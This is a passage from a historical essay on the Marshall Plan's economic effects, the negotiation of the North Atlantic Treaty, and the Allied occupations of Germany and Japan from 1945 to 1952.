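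The Korean War changed the purpose of the aid. In September 1950 the ECA told recipients that more of the aid would go to rearmament. Aid to Britain stopped that December, and at the end of 1951 a new Mutual Security Agency took over the ECA's work.

### Whether the aid caused the recovery

By the end of 1951, industrial production in the participating countries was 55 per cent higher than in 1947. The Congressional Research Service puts it at 35 per cent above the 1938 level, while the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) gives 41 per cent. These figures imply that output in 1947 was only about 9 to 13 per cent below its pre-war level. Farm output missed its target, and Europe had 25 million more people to feed. But the gold and dollar deficit fell from over $8 billion in 1947 to just over $2 billion in 1952.

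Milward argued that recovery was well under way before the aid arrived. In most participating countries industry had regained its pre-war output by 1947, and governments were short of dollars partly because they were investing so much in American machinery. He calculated that most could have kept buying the machinery without American aid by cutting imports of food and other consumer goods, though France and the Netherlands could not have.

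Milward argues persuasively that Europe was not close to economic collapse, but his alternative would still have demanded a great deal of people who had been short of food for years. In 1947 the French government had already cut the bread ration below its wartime level. Industry had not yet recovered in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which later received 56 per cent of the aid to individual countries.

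The money alone cannot explain the boom. Suppose a country received aid worth 2.5 per cent of its output each year for four years and invested all of it. If every $100 invested added $20 a year to output, the country would be producing 2 per cent more after four years. Output in the recipient countries rose by about 33 per cent.

Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan reached a similar result in *The Marshall Plan* (1992). They compared growth across countries that received different amounts of aid, and found that the aid added little through investment, government spending and imports. Their results suggest that it added about half a percentage point a year to growth in a typical recipient, or about 2 per cent to output over four years. One weakness of the comparison is that the ECA gave more to countries with larger dollar deficits, which may have been growing faster because they were investing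 heavily, or more slowly because of war damage.

In their 1991 paper *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program*, Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued that the aid worked mainly by changing policy. After the First World War, European governments had struggled with inflation and with quarrels over who should bear the costs. Marshall aid eased similar conflicts after the Second because workers and employers had more to share, and its conditions pushed governments to balance budgets and remove controls. DeLong and Eichengreen used Argentina to illustrate what might otherwise have happened. Argentina was rich in 1945 but fell behind after its government chose heavy controls and closed markets.

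The French concessions over counterpart money support this argument, but other cases fit it less well. Italy's central bank tightened credit in 1947, before Congress had voted on the plan. The Western occupation authorities introduced West Germany's new currency, and Britain took a quarter of the aid while keeping many of its controls. Crafts (2011) reviewed this literature in *The Marshall Plan* and judged the direct effects on growth positive but modest, but thought the effects through policy may have been larger. That seems fair, though nobody has measured the effects on policy nearly as well as the direct ones.

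*Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) compares Italian provinces, which avoids the problem of comparing whole countries. Some provinces received larger Marshall grants than others to rebuild public infrastructure such as roads and railways, for reasons that the two economists consider largely unrelated to the provinces' prospects. Farm output grew faster in provinces that could modernise more quickly, above all for perishable crops, which need good transport. According to a summary of the study, provinces with larger grants also gained more industrial firms and workers, developed more patents, and replaced farm labour with tractors sooner.

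This is the best evidence that the projects themselves had lasting effects. It cannot show how much the aid raised Italian output as a whole, because some of the new firms and workers may have come from other provinces. It also leaves out anything that affected all provinces alike, such as sounder money or a steady supply of American coal.

The United States intended the aid to bring political stability as well as growth, and its effect on stability is even harder to measure. George Kennan thought four fifths of the plan's psychological effect came before the first supplies arrived. By one estimate, communist strength in western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951, but the journalist Theodore White wrote in 1953 that poor workers had seen little benefit and remained loyal to the party. French communists still won about a quarter of the vote in 1951, though neither they nor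 the Italian communists had returned to government.

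## The North Atlantic Treaty, 1947–51

The Marshall Plan offered western European governments dollars, but nobody had promised to defend them. In December 1947 another conference on the future of Germany broke down, and within weeks Bevin asked Washington for a military commitment.

### Bevin's request

Bevin began by proposing a union of western European democracies rather than an American alliance. In *The First Aim of British Foreign Policy*, Bevin (1948) told the Cabinet on 4 January that economic recovery alone would not stop Soviet pressure. Britain would lead the union, with American and Commonwealth backing, and he thought it need not be a formal alliance. He hoped that, if it drew on colonial resources, it could equal the United States and the Soviet Union in power and show that Britain was "not subservient" to either.

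British officials, like the American officials Leffler describes, feared subversion more than invasion. They thought that feeling more secure would give western Europeans the confidence to rebuild their economies and resist communist propaganda (Folly 2012, *Protecting the Northern flank, or keeping the Cold War out of Scandinavia*).

Britain could not provide that confidence itself. In 1947 its chiefs of staff had decided to defend the British Isles, the sea routes and the Middle East, but to send no army to the continent. They wanted American reinforcements to go there instead. On 27 January 1948 the British ambassador, Lord Inverchapel, admitted to Robert Lovett, the American under secretary of state, that London could not yet say what its forces would do in Europe. He asked whether the United States would join Britain in a general commitment to fight an aggressor (Inverchapel, 1948, *The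 British Ambassador (Inverchapel) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

Lovett put him off. Congress was considering the Marshall Plan and might reject it if news of a military commitment got out. Hickerson's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1948) records Lovett telling the ambassador, "You are in effect asking us to pour concrete before we see the blueprints". Lovett also wanted the Europeans to take the initiative, as they had over Marshall aid.

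Britain and France signed an alliance against Germany at Dunkirk in March 1947, and later offered similar treaties to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. American officials preferred the model of the 1947 Rio treaty, in which the American republics promised to help one another against any attacker. After the communist coup in Prague, the five European governments adopted this broader pledge. In the Brussels Treaty of 17 March 1948, each promised an ally under attack in Europe "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power".

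By then Bevin had found a stronger argument in Norway's fear of Soviet pressure. On 8 March the Norwegian foreign minister, Halvard Lange, told the British that Moscow might soon demand a pact with Norway, and asked what help his country could expect. Three days later the British Embassy (1948) passed on Bevin's proposal for an Atlantic pact that would include the United States and Canada. Marshall agreed to secret talks almost at once. Folly points out that the British were divided over Norway and that the chiefs of staff would have accepted a neutral Scandinavia. Bevin's alarm was probably real, but it also helped his case for the pact.

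### The Vandenberg Resolution

Lovett and Vandenberg then drafted a resolution that let the Senate state its terms before any treaty existed. The Senate passed it by 64 votes to 4 on 11 June 1948. It advised the president to associate the United States, "by constitutional process", with regional defence arrangements based on self-help and mutual aid. These terms meant that the Europeans would have to contribute to their own defence and that Congress would keep its powers.

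The resolution was not binding, and the Gisborne Herald's *Regional Alliances Approved by American Senate* (1948) noted that it promised no immediate American backing for the Brussels allies. But it made a repeat of 1919 less likely, because most senators had now endorsed the principle. The U.S. Senate (1948) also called for a voluntary agreement to lift the United Nations veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Evatt had sought much the same in San Francisco, against American opposition. Washington could now support the idea at little risk, since Moscow was free to refuse.

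In late June the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States, Canada and the five Brussels allies began negotiating in Washington on 6 July.

### "As it deems necessary"

The Europeans wanted a pledge as close as possible to the one in the Brussels Treaty. But only Congress can declare war under the US Constitution, and senators would not approve a treaty that seemed to take that decision away from Congress.

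| Text | What members would do after an attack | Who would judge what was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels Treaty, March 1948 | Give all the military and other aid in their power | Little left to judge |
| Atlantic draft, early February 1949 | Act "forthwith", by military or other means, as "may be necessary" | Unclear |
| Connally's suggestions, 14 February | Regard the attack as a threat to the peace of all, and act | Each member |
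| Article 5, April 1949 | Regard it as an attack on all, and act "forthwith", with armed force as one option | Each member |

Acheson went through the draft with Connally and Vandenberg in February 1949. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for 5 February records that Vandenberg wanted to remove "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". He objected to the last phrase because it left open who would decide what was necessary. Connally feared an automatic declaration of war. Charles Bohlen, Acheson's adviser, conceded that the United States was in one sense giving more than it would receive, but said the treaty would work only if all its members joined willingly.

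On 14 February, after an unplanned Senate debate on the treaty, both senators insisted that there must be no obligation, "moral or otherwise", to go to war. Connally proposed the words "as it may deem necessary", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) of that day. The administration accepted the idea but wanted to keep a mention of force. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1949) records that Truman backed a draft that included "the use of armed force", would retreat from it only "after a stout fight", and planned to telephone Connally himself.

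In the final text each member promises to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The senators had won the right for each member to judge what action was necessary, and Article 11 added that members would carry out the treaty according to their own constitutions. The Europeans had kept "forthwith", the mention of force and the principle that an attack on one was an attack on all. If the Soviet Union invaded France, the United States would be legally bound to respond, but it could limit itself to supplying weapons and imposing sanctions if it honestly thought these would be enough.

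This compromise was better at deterring Moscow than at reassuring Paris. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Moscow valued conquering western Europe at 50 and a war with the United States at minus 200. It would attack only if it put the chance of American intervention below 20 per cent. A treaty that raised this chance from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore deter an attack as surely as an automatic pledge, but a French minister would hardly feel safe with a 30 per cent chance of rescue. Denis Healey, who later became British defence secretary, estimated that it took 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians and 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

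### Islands, Algeria and Germany

The American negotiators wanted bases as well as European goodwill. Connally understood that one of the treaty's main benefits would be the use of bases in Greenland and Iceland, and said that without them the United States "would not be getting very much". Portugal, which held the Azores, was invited to join even though it was a dictatorship. Denmark, which held Greenland, was also invited, as were Iceland, Italy and Norway.

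France insisted that the treaty cover Algeria, which it governed as part of France. CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, attributes the careful wording of Article 5 partly to the American wish not to defend European colonies. Algeria was a large exception. Its inclusion also strengthened the case for admitting Italy, which has no Atlantic coast, as the Dutch ambassador remarks in the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1949).

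Acheson gave the senators another reason for the treaty. The occupation of Germany was winding down, and he doubted that France would ever accept this without a pact like this one. It would protect France against Germany as well as the Soviet Union.

Twelve governments signed on 4 April 1949, and the Senate approved the treaty on 21 July by 82 votes to 13.

### From a promise to an army

During the Senate hearings, a senator asked Acheson whether the treaty would require the United States to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe. He answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". In the autumn, just after news of the Soviet atomic test, Congress voted about $1.3 billion in military aid, most of it for the new allies.

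In response to the Korean War, Truman announced in September 1950 that he would send more troops to Europe, while Acheson pressed the allies to accept West German rearmament. Taft and other Republicans argued that the president needed Congress's approval to send an army abroad in peacetime. After three months of debate, the Senate passed *US-Senate resolution 99* (1951) on 4 April by 69 votes to 21. The resolution approved General Dwight Eisenhower's appointment as supreme commander, which the allies had requested unanimously, and the placing of American forces under him. The Senate also supported sending four more divisions but asked Truman to consult Congress before sending any ground troops.

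Article 5 had not required the United States to send these divisions, and the war in Korea explains their timing better than the treaty does. The Europeans valued them more than the treaty's wording, because a Soviet attack would now kill American soldiers, and Congress would then find it very hard to decide that force was unnecessary.

Byun (2024) suggests that the allies wanted more than American weapons because, if they armed themselves heavily so that the Americans could leave, Moscow might attack before they were ready. He argues that this gave them reason to undermine American plans for withdrawal, and finds that they frustrated such plans during the first decade of the Cold War.

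### Lundestad's invitation

This history is the best evidence for Lundestad's thesis, in his 1986 article *Empire by Invitation?*, that American influence in western Europe grew faster than Soviet influence after the war and that Europeans had asked for much of it. By "empire" he meant a hierarchy in which one state is far stronger than the others but does not necessarily rule them. The invitations explain why American influence met so little resistance, but he did not claim that they caused American policy, since Washington had its own reasons for accepting them.

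Reviewers in a 2014 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable debated whether "empire" was a useful way to describe the American role. Dobson and Marsh stress how little control Washington had after 1950, when it could neither topple inconvenient western European leaders nor rely on aid to decide outcomes. Their point counts more against "empire" than against "invitation". Bevin's Cabinet paper raises a different difficulty, because he invited the Americans in the hope of making Britain their equal. By 1949 his officials had concluded that this was beyond Britain's means.

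A more serious objection is that governments issued the invitations, and many of their citizens disagreed. The House of Commons approved the treaty by 333 votes to 6, and NATO's *Approved Summary Minutes* (1949) describes the Canadian parliament as unanimous. But about a third of the votes cast in the French National Assembly (395 to 189) and the Italian Chamber of Deputies (342 to 170) were against. In Reykjavik the police used tear gas on a crowd outside parliament. Portuguese voters had no free choice of government, and most Algerians had no effective say in French policy. Still, elected majorities approved the treaty in most member states, which is about as much popular consent as most treaties receive.

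The governments that issued these invitations also depended on American money. Britain had already spent most of its loan when Bevin made his request, and France and Italy were living on emergency aid. In Italy, Washington also helped to decide who would be in power to invite it. In March 1948 Marshall warned that Italians would lose American aid if they voted the communists into power, and the CIA secretly financed the Christian Democrats. They won the April election, and a year later their government joined the alliance.

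### Money without fear

American aid does not fully explain which countries joined the alliance. Of the sixteen governments that had met in Paris in July 1947, ten signed the treaty. Greece and Turkey wanted to join but had to wait until 1952, Austria was still under occupation, and the other three chose to stay out.

| | Took Marshall aid | Took none |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in April 1949 | Ten European states | Canada |
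| Stayed out by choice | Sweden, Ireland | Switzerland |

Ireland refused to join while Britain held Northern Ireland. It could safely refuse because any Soviet army would first have to cross the territory of several allies, and the allies would defend that territory whether or not Ireland signed. In this respect American protection did resemble Kindleberger's public good.

Sweden had more reason to fear the Soviet Union, but it had come through the war undamaged and had a strong air force. In May 1948 it proposed a neutral defence pact with Norway and Denmark. Norway wanted ties to the West, and American officials made it known that Atlantic allies would get weapons first. Soon after the Scandinavian talks failed in January 1949, Moscow offered Norway a non-aggression pact. Norway declined and joined the Atlantic talks, but promised to allow no foreign bases in peacetime. Folly reports that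 historians generally agree that geography, tradition and domestic politics mattered more to the Scandinavian decisions than outside pressure. Fear of Moscow was therefore not enough to bring a government into an alliance if it had another way to protect itself.

Before 1947, when fear of Moscow was weaker, American wealth was enough to bring governments into the IMF and to make Britain accept strict terms for its loan. But the United States did not plan to keep an army in Europe permanently. At Yalta, Roosevelt had told Stalin that American troops would probably leave within two years.

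Some Europeans wanted an American guarantee even then. France had obtained one against Germany in 1919, but the Senate never voted on it. In 1946 Byrnes offered a treaty among the four occupying powers to keep Germany disarmed for 25 years, and Moscow turned it down. So the European demand for protection was older than the fear of Stalin, and that fear mainly made the United States more willing to provide it.

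Without a Soviet threat, western European governments would probably still have joined the economic institutions and taken American loans. They might also have obtained a treaty against German rearmament. Large grants would have been much harder to get through Congress, and an American army in Europe in 1951 is difficult to imagine. American wealth seems to explain why governments accepted the economic rules, and fear of the Soviet Union seems to explain why so many of them also wanted American soldiers. The two causes can't be separated completely, because poverty was one reason officials feared communism, and some feared Moscow well before 1947.

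## Occupied Germany and Japan, 1945–52

Unlike Sweden, which could decline an American guarantee, Germany and Japan were occupied from 1945 by foreign armies they could not expel. They could gain almost nothing by refusing, so the victors could set nearly any terms. But the victors still needed local officials to carry out their orders, and money from Congress to keep people alive until the two economies revived. Within three years, both needs had led the victors to change their terms.

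### Germany under Potsdam and JCS 1067

Truman, Stalin and Attlee agreed on the first rules for occupied Germany at Potsdam in the summer of 1945. The Office of the Historian's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference* (1945) gave the American, British, Soviet and French commanders supreme authority in their own zones and joint authority, as the Control Council, over matters that affected the whole country. They were to disarm Germany, destroy the Nazi party and prepare for democracy later. Germany would have no government for the time being, but it would remain a single economic unit, with living standards no higher than the average for Europe outside Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would take reparations from its own zone. It would also receive a quarter of the industrial equipment in the western zones that a peaceful Germany did not need, supplying food, coal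 and other goods in exchange for three fifths of that share.

The three powers at Potsdam had not invited France, and the French commander used his veto in the Control Council to block the central departments their plan depended on.

The American commander also had his own orders, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in April 1945 as JCS 1067. They partly reflected the ideas of Morgenthau, who had wanted to strip Germany of heavy industry. The *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (ibiblio, 1945) calls Germany "a defeated enemy nation" and forbids the commander to take any steps towards its economic rehabilitation beyond what the occupation requires. He was to govern through German officials as far as possible, but also to dismiss everyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, even if the administration needed them. He could not do both, because so many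 judges, teachers and engineers had joined the party.

The Americans collected well over a million questionnaires from Germans in their zone and fell far behind in reviewing them. In 1946 they passed the work to German tribunals, which received about 13 million registration forms and classed far more people as "followers" than as offenders.

The economic orders made an exception for production needed to prevent disease and unrest that might endanger the troops, and General Lucius Clay, who ran the American zone, interpreted this exception broadly. When Washington published the orders in October 1945, it added that the Potsdam terms, which called for more coal and food, prevailed wherever the two differed.

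Even so, in the spring of 1946 the official ration in the American zone fell from 1,550 calories a day to under 1,300. The United States and Britain were paying for imported food, while the Soviet Union removed machinery and goods from the east and contributed nothing to those imports. Clay thought American taxpayers were in effect financing German reparations. In May he stopped dismantling factories for delivery abroad, and in January 1947 the British and Americans merged the economies of their zones.

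A new directive replaced JCS 1067 in July 1947. Papers Past's *America Has New Plan for Germany's Recovery* reports that the directive told Clay to help Germans reach a higher standard of living and to resist any attempt to impose foreign forms of government on them. Leffler's explanation predicts this change in 1947, and the fear of communism helped to justify it. But Clay's quarrel with Moscow over the cost of food had begun a year earlier.

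### The currency reform of June 1948

Hitler's government had paid for the war largely by creating money while it froze prices. By 1947 Germans had far more Reichsmarks than there were goods to spend them on at legal prices, so shopkeepers hid their stock and people traded in cigarettes. The Americans printed new notes in the United States and shipped them to Germany in secret. German experts drafted the currency laws in a guarded barracks near Kassel but had little influence on the main decisions.

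On 20 June 1948 each person in the three western zones could exchange 40 Reichsmarks for 40 Deutsche Marks, and another 20 later. Wages and rents carried over one for one, but savings eventually converted at 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones. A family with 5,000 Reichsmarks in the bank ended up with about 325 marks, while a merchant with a warehouse of hidden cloth lost nothing. An elected German government would have found it hard to impose such losses on savers. In 1952 the West German parliament put a levy on surviving property to compensate people who had lost theirs.

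Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy in the merged zones, lifted most price controls at the same time without waiting for Allied approval. Goods appeared in the shops overnight, and recorded industrial output rose by about half within six months. The historian Werner Abelshauser argues that this figure exaggerates the effect, because recovery had begun in 1947 and firms had been concealing part of their output. Prices and unemployment rose too, and in November millions of workers stopped work for a day in protest.

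### The Basic Law and the powers the Allies kept

The Control Council collapsed in March 1948. According to *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (German History in Documents and Images, 1948), the Americans and British then overcame French opposition to a West German state. On 1 July the western commanders authorized the heads of the eleven state governments to call an assembly, write a constitution and put it to a referendum.

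The eleven West German minister presidents did not want to make the division of Germany permanent. As German History in Documents and Images' *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948) explains, they offered a "parliamentary council" in place of a constituent assembly and a provisional "basic law" in place of a constitution. They also wanted the state parliaments to approve it instead of holding a referendum. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* shows that later that month they agreed to accept a referendum if the Allies insisted, but in the end none was held.

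The 65 members of the council, chaired by Konrad Adenauer, drew mainly on German experience. Under the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War, hostile parties had often combined to bring down a chancellor without agreeing on a successor. The Basic Law therefore lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing another. The Allies insisted on a federal state, and in March 1949 they objected that the draft gave the central government too much control over taxes. The Social Democrats refused to weaken its powers much further, and the Allied foreign ministers largely gave way.

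The Federal Republic began with much less than full sovereignty. The Occupation Statute, as printed by CVCE (2003), reserved to the Allies disarmament, foreign affairs, reparations and controls on the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, among other fields. A British minister told parliament that German authorities could run their own affairs outside those fields, although the Allies could still step in to protect security or democratic government (Hansard, 1949). A secret *Agreed Memorandum Regarding the Principles Governing the Exercise of Powers and Responsibilities* (1949) went further by letting the three Allied governments keep supreme authority and alter any German law.

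### A constitution written in nine days

Japan still had a government in August 1945. The emperor ordered his forces to surrender, the ministries went on working, and MacArthur issued his instructions through them. He needed them because he had only a few thousand officials, few of whom spoke Japanese, for more than 70 million people. He also had more freedom than Clay had in Germany, since no other power had its own zone in Japan. An eleven-nation Far Eastern Commission in Washington was supposed to set policy, but the United States had a veto and could act alone until the members agreed.

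In their declaration of July 1945, quoted in Schlager Group's *Constitution of Japan*, the Allies had promised Japan a government based on "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". A Japanese committee began to revise the 1889 constitution. The *Constitutional Investigation Committee Provisional Draft Published in the Mainichi Shimbun* (1946) opened with the words "Japan is a monarchy" and left sovereign power with the emperor. MacArthur decided to have his own staff write a different draft. The Far Eastern Commission, which was to have a say in constitutional reform, would soon hold its first meeting, and some of its members wanted to put the emperor on trial.

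MacArthur's staff drafted a new Japanese constitution of 92 articles between 4 and 12 February 1946. The draft made the emperor a symbol with no political power, gave women equal rights, and renounced war and armed forces. Japan's National Diet Library dates the government's effective acceptance to 22 February. American officers had told the ministers that the draft was the best protection for the emperor, and that MacArthur might publish it himself if they refused.

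Japanese officials and politicians still changed the American draft of the constitution. They obtained a second chamber and removed a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of land. Socialists in the Diet, the Japanese parliament, added a right to a minimum standard of living. *The genesis of Articles 10 and 14* (Wetherall, 2007) traces how protection against discrimination by nationality entered the drafts and then disappeared from them. The American text had made all "natural persons" equal and banned discrimination by national origin. The final text refers to "the people", a word that in the Japanese normally means Japanese nationals, and this mattered to the hundreds of thousands of Koreans living in Japan.

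The lower house approved the constitution by 421 votes to 8 in August 1946, but the vote is poor evidence of free choice because American censors kept the press from discussing who had written it. Japan's later choice to leave the constitution unchanged is better evidence. In January 1947 MacArthur told the prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, that the Diet could review it once it had been in force for a year, but the Diet did not take up the offer. More than seventy years later, Japanese politicians still had not amended it.

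### Land, companies and the change of course

In 1945 tenants farmed about 46 per cent of Japan's cultivated land. The agriculture ministry, which had wanted reform for years, drafted a mild law, and MacArthur's staff demanded a stronger one. From 1946 the state bought all the land of absentee landlords, and usually all but about one hectare of what each resident landlord rented out, and sold it to the tenants. Village committees of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers handled the details. The price of the land stayed fixed while wholesale prices rose about eightfold between 1946 and 1948, so a landlord paid in 1948 received perhaps an eighth of the original value. By 1950 tenants farmed only about a tenth of the land. The reform lasted because millions of farming families now had land they could lose, and because Japanese officials already knew how to carry it out.

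The attempt to break up big business had less support. Four family groups, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about a quarter of Japan's corporate capital. MacArthur's staff dissolved the parent companies and sold the families' shares. A law of December 1947 allowed the staff to split the operating companies as well, and they listed 325 candidates. By then American businessmen and Republican senators were attacking the programme as socialism, and the army wanted Japan to start paying for its own food. Kennan visited Tokyo early in 1948 and argued that further reform would leave the country open to communism. That October Washington formally made economic recovery its first priority in Japan. The occupation authorities split only eleven of the listed companies.

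Much of what remained of the American programme depended on whether anyone in the country wanted it.

| American aim | In western Germany | In Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Remove wartime leaders from public life | Many dismissed officials had returned by the early 1950s | Most of the 200,000 or so people barred from office had returned by 1952 |
| Break up large firms | The chemical giant IG Farben stayed divided; the three big banks had reunited by 1958 | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, split in three, reunited in 1964 |
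| One common school for all children | Bavaria and other states delayed until the Americans gave up | New schools opened in 1947 and lasted |
| Permanent disarmament | A new army in 1955, at Washington's request | A police reserve of 75,000 in 1950, on MacArthur's orders |

### Dodge and the yen

Consumer prices in Japan rose by more than 80 per cent in 1948. Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker who had helped draft the plan behind the German currency reform, arrived in February 1949 with authority to stop the inflation. He did not need to cancel savings, because inflation had already destroyed most of them. He made the government run a surplus, halted new loans from a state bank that had been financing industry with newly created money, and fixed a single exchange rate of 360 yen to the dollar. Prices fell in 1950.

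The "Dodge Line" caused a severe slump. Firms closed, and the government dismissed well over 100,000 railway and other public workers. Nobody can say how the policy would have ended, because the Korean War began in June 1950 and the American army started buying trucks, cloth and repairs in Japan. By the end of 1953 it had spent roughly $2.3 billion there, more than Japan had received in American aid since its surrender.

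That aid came to about $2 billion. The United States later claimed $3.2 billion from West Germany for postwar assistance, including $1.4 billion in Marshall aid. The remaining $1.8 billion or so was mainly for earlier food and supplies. Excluding the Marshall Plan and soldiers' pay, relief for the two defeated countries cost about as much as the loan to Britain. The occupied countries also paid. In Japan, housing and serving the occupying army took about a third of the government's budget at first.

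### Japan's two treaties of 1951

John Foster Dulles, a Republican lawyer whom Truman had appointed to negotiate the peace, wanted Japan to rearm heavily. Yoshida refused to go beyond a small force, partly because of the pacifist clause Americans had written into Japan's constitution. But he had already offered the United States bases in 1950 to speed up the end of the occupation.

The peace treaty with Japan was lenient. Japan lost its empire, and the countries it had occupied could claim reparations, mostly as Japanese labour and services. Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines feared a Japanese revival and obtained American defence treaties before they signed the peace treaty. The Soviet Union attended the conference in San Francisco but did not sign, and neither Chinese government was invited.

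The security treaty was much less generous. American forces could stay in Japan and put down riots at the Japanese government's request, but the United States did not explicitly promise to defend the country. Japan could not end the treaty without American agreement. The United States also kept control of Okinawa, the site of its largest bases, until 1972. Senators then signalled that they might block the peace treaty if Japan recognised Beijing, and in December Yoshida promised to deal with the Nationalist government on Taiwan instead.

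In 1951 Japan's lower house approved the peace treaty by 307 votes to 47 and the security treaty by 289 to 71. These votes show only that Japanese politicians preferred the treaties to the alternative, a longer occupation. In 1960, despite huge protests, Japan and the United States replaced the security treaty with one that included an American promise to defend Japan. Since 1970 either government has been able to end it with a year's notice, and neither has. That is much stronger evidence of consent than the 1951 votes.

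### Coal, steel and old debts

West Germany recovered its sovereignty in stages and made concessions for some of them. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to place French and German coal and steel under a joint authority, open to other countries. An international body already controlled the sale of Ruhr coal and steel, and the occupying powers limited how much steel Germans could make. Under Schuman's plan France would accept the same supervision as Germany. Adenauer, by now chancellor, agreed at once. The Bundestag, the West German parliament, approved the treaty in January 1952 by 232 votes to 143, with the Social Democrats opposed. Acheson had urged Schuman to take the lead on Germany, but the plan came from Monnet's office in Paris, and it gave the United States neither membership nor a veto.

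On 6 March 1951 the Allies let the Federal Republic open a foreign ministry. The Office of the Historian's *Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany* lists a letter from Adenauer to the Allied High Commission on the same day. In this exchange of letters he accepted liability for Germany's prewar foreign debts and for the cost of postwar aid. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane explains in a VoxEU article that the occupying powers had made a debt settlement one of the conditions of full sovereignty.

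The banker Hermann Abs, who negotiated for Germany in London, insisted that Germany could pay only what it earned from exports, which set each creditor against the others. The United States cut its claim from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion on condition that Germany also settled with its prewar lenders. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the agreement of February 1953 cancelled nearly 15 billion of about 30 billion marks of debt. At 4.2 marks to the dollar, the American concession was worth 8.4 billion marks, more than half of the relief. The concession equalled about 4 per cent of American defence spending in 1953. The Bundestag at first refused to ratify the agreement because it seemed too generous to France.

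The United States wrote off nearly two thirds of its postwar claim on West Germany, a former enemy, while Britain, an ally, had to repay its 1945 loan in full. The comparison is not quite fair, because the United States had also cancelled most of Britain's wartime Lend-Lease account. Still, American officials had come to fear the Soviet Union between their negotiations with Britain and those with Germany.

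Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2019), in *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement*, compare German public spending after 1953 with an estimate of what it would have been without debt relief. They conclude that the agreement allowed more social spending and probably helped growth. But West Germany was not paying these debts before 1953, because countries that took Marshall aid had agreed to hold back their claims. The agreement therefore increased its actual payments, and the relief saved money only compared with what creditors might have demanded later. Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, instead stresses that the agreement let Germany borrow abroad again. Some interest on the 1920s loans fell due only if Germany reunited, and in 1990 Germany issued bonds to pay it.

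Full sovereignty, apart from Allied rights over Berlin and a final peace, came in May 1955 along with membership of the Atlantic alliance.

### Why these two settlements lasted

Most attempts to replace another country's government turn out badly. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, an extract from an essay by the political scientist Alexander Downes, reports that more than 40 per cent of countries that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. *Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examines seventy twentieth-century cases and finds that sponsoring elections and new institutions brings democracy only where conditions already favour it, meaning a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some experience of representative government. Their summary for policymakers, International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to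 Democracy*, adds that American interventions did no better than those of other democracies, and that democracies did no better than dictatorships.

Germany and Japan met all three conditions. Few other countries in the sample did, so the statistics cannot show how much American policy added. Comparing individual cases helps a little.

| Case | Total defeat and occupation | Earlier elected government | Industrial economy | Soviet threat | What followed |
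|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany from 1945 | Yes | Yes, until 1933 | Yes | Yes | Lasting democracy |
| Japan from 1945 | Yes | Partly, until 1932 | Yes | Yes | Lasting democracy |
| Germany from 1918 | No | Partly | Yes | Weaker | Dictatorship in 1933 |
| South Korea from 1945 | Yes, as a Japanese colony | No | No | Yes | Mostly authoritarian rule until 1987 |
| Iraq from 2003 | Yes | Limited, until 1958 | No | No | Civil war |

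South Korea is the most useful comparison. American troops under MacArthur's command occupied it in the same years, and it had land reform, large amounts of American aid and a communist army across the border. Its people were about as homogeneous as the Japanese. But it was much poorer than Japan, which had never allowed it a parliament. A Soviet threat and American money evidently did not produce democracy by themselves. The threat often hindered democracy, because it gave Washington a reason to support any firmly anti-communist government.

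In Germany and Japan the occupiers could call on people who had worked in elected systems. Adenauer had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. Shidehara Kijūrō, the prime minister who accepted the American draft constitution, had been foreign minister in the party cabinets of the 1920s. Earlier institutions probably best explain why democratic government worked so quickly, but they were not sufficient. East Germany had the same history and the same defeat, but its Soviet occupier wanted a dictatorship.

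Total defeat mattered most because it prevented a repeat of 1918, when the German army went home claiming that politicians had betrayed it. It also explains why almost no one attacked the occupying troops. But it cannot explain why either country kept its new institutions after it was free to change them. Iraq's army collapsed just as completely in 2003, and the occupation there turned out very differently.

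Economic recovery does more than the new institutions to explain why West Germans came to accept the postwar order. In American surveys from 1947, about half of Germans still thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off, and some 42 per cent chose the peacetime years under Hitler, while only 2 per cent chose the present. By 1963 more than 60 per cent chose the present. The Federal Republic's institutions were fourteen years old by then, and for most of that time the economy had been growing faster than almost any other in Europe. The Weimar Republic had lasted about as long, but by 1932 it had some six million unemployed.

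## How the order outlasted American economic predominance

Economic recovery helped reconcile West Germany and Japan to the postwar order, but it also shrank the American lead. At Maddison's prices, the United States produced 27 per cent of world output in 1950 and about 22 per cent in 1973. IMF estimates, which use newer price comparisons, put its share at roughly 15 per cent in 2025. Kindleberger's theory implies that the order should have weakened over those years. One part did collapse in August 1971, when President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, but most of the institutions survived and took in more members.

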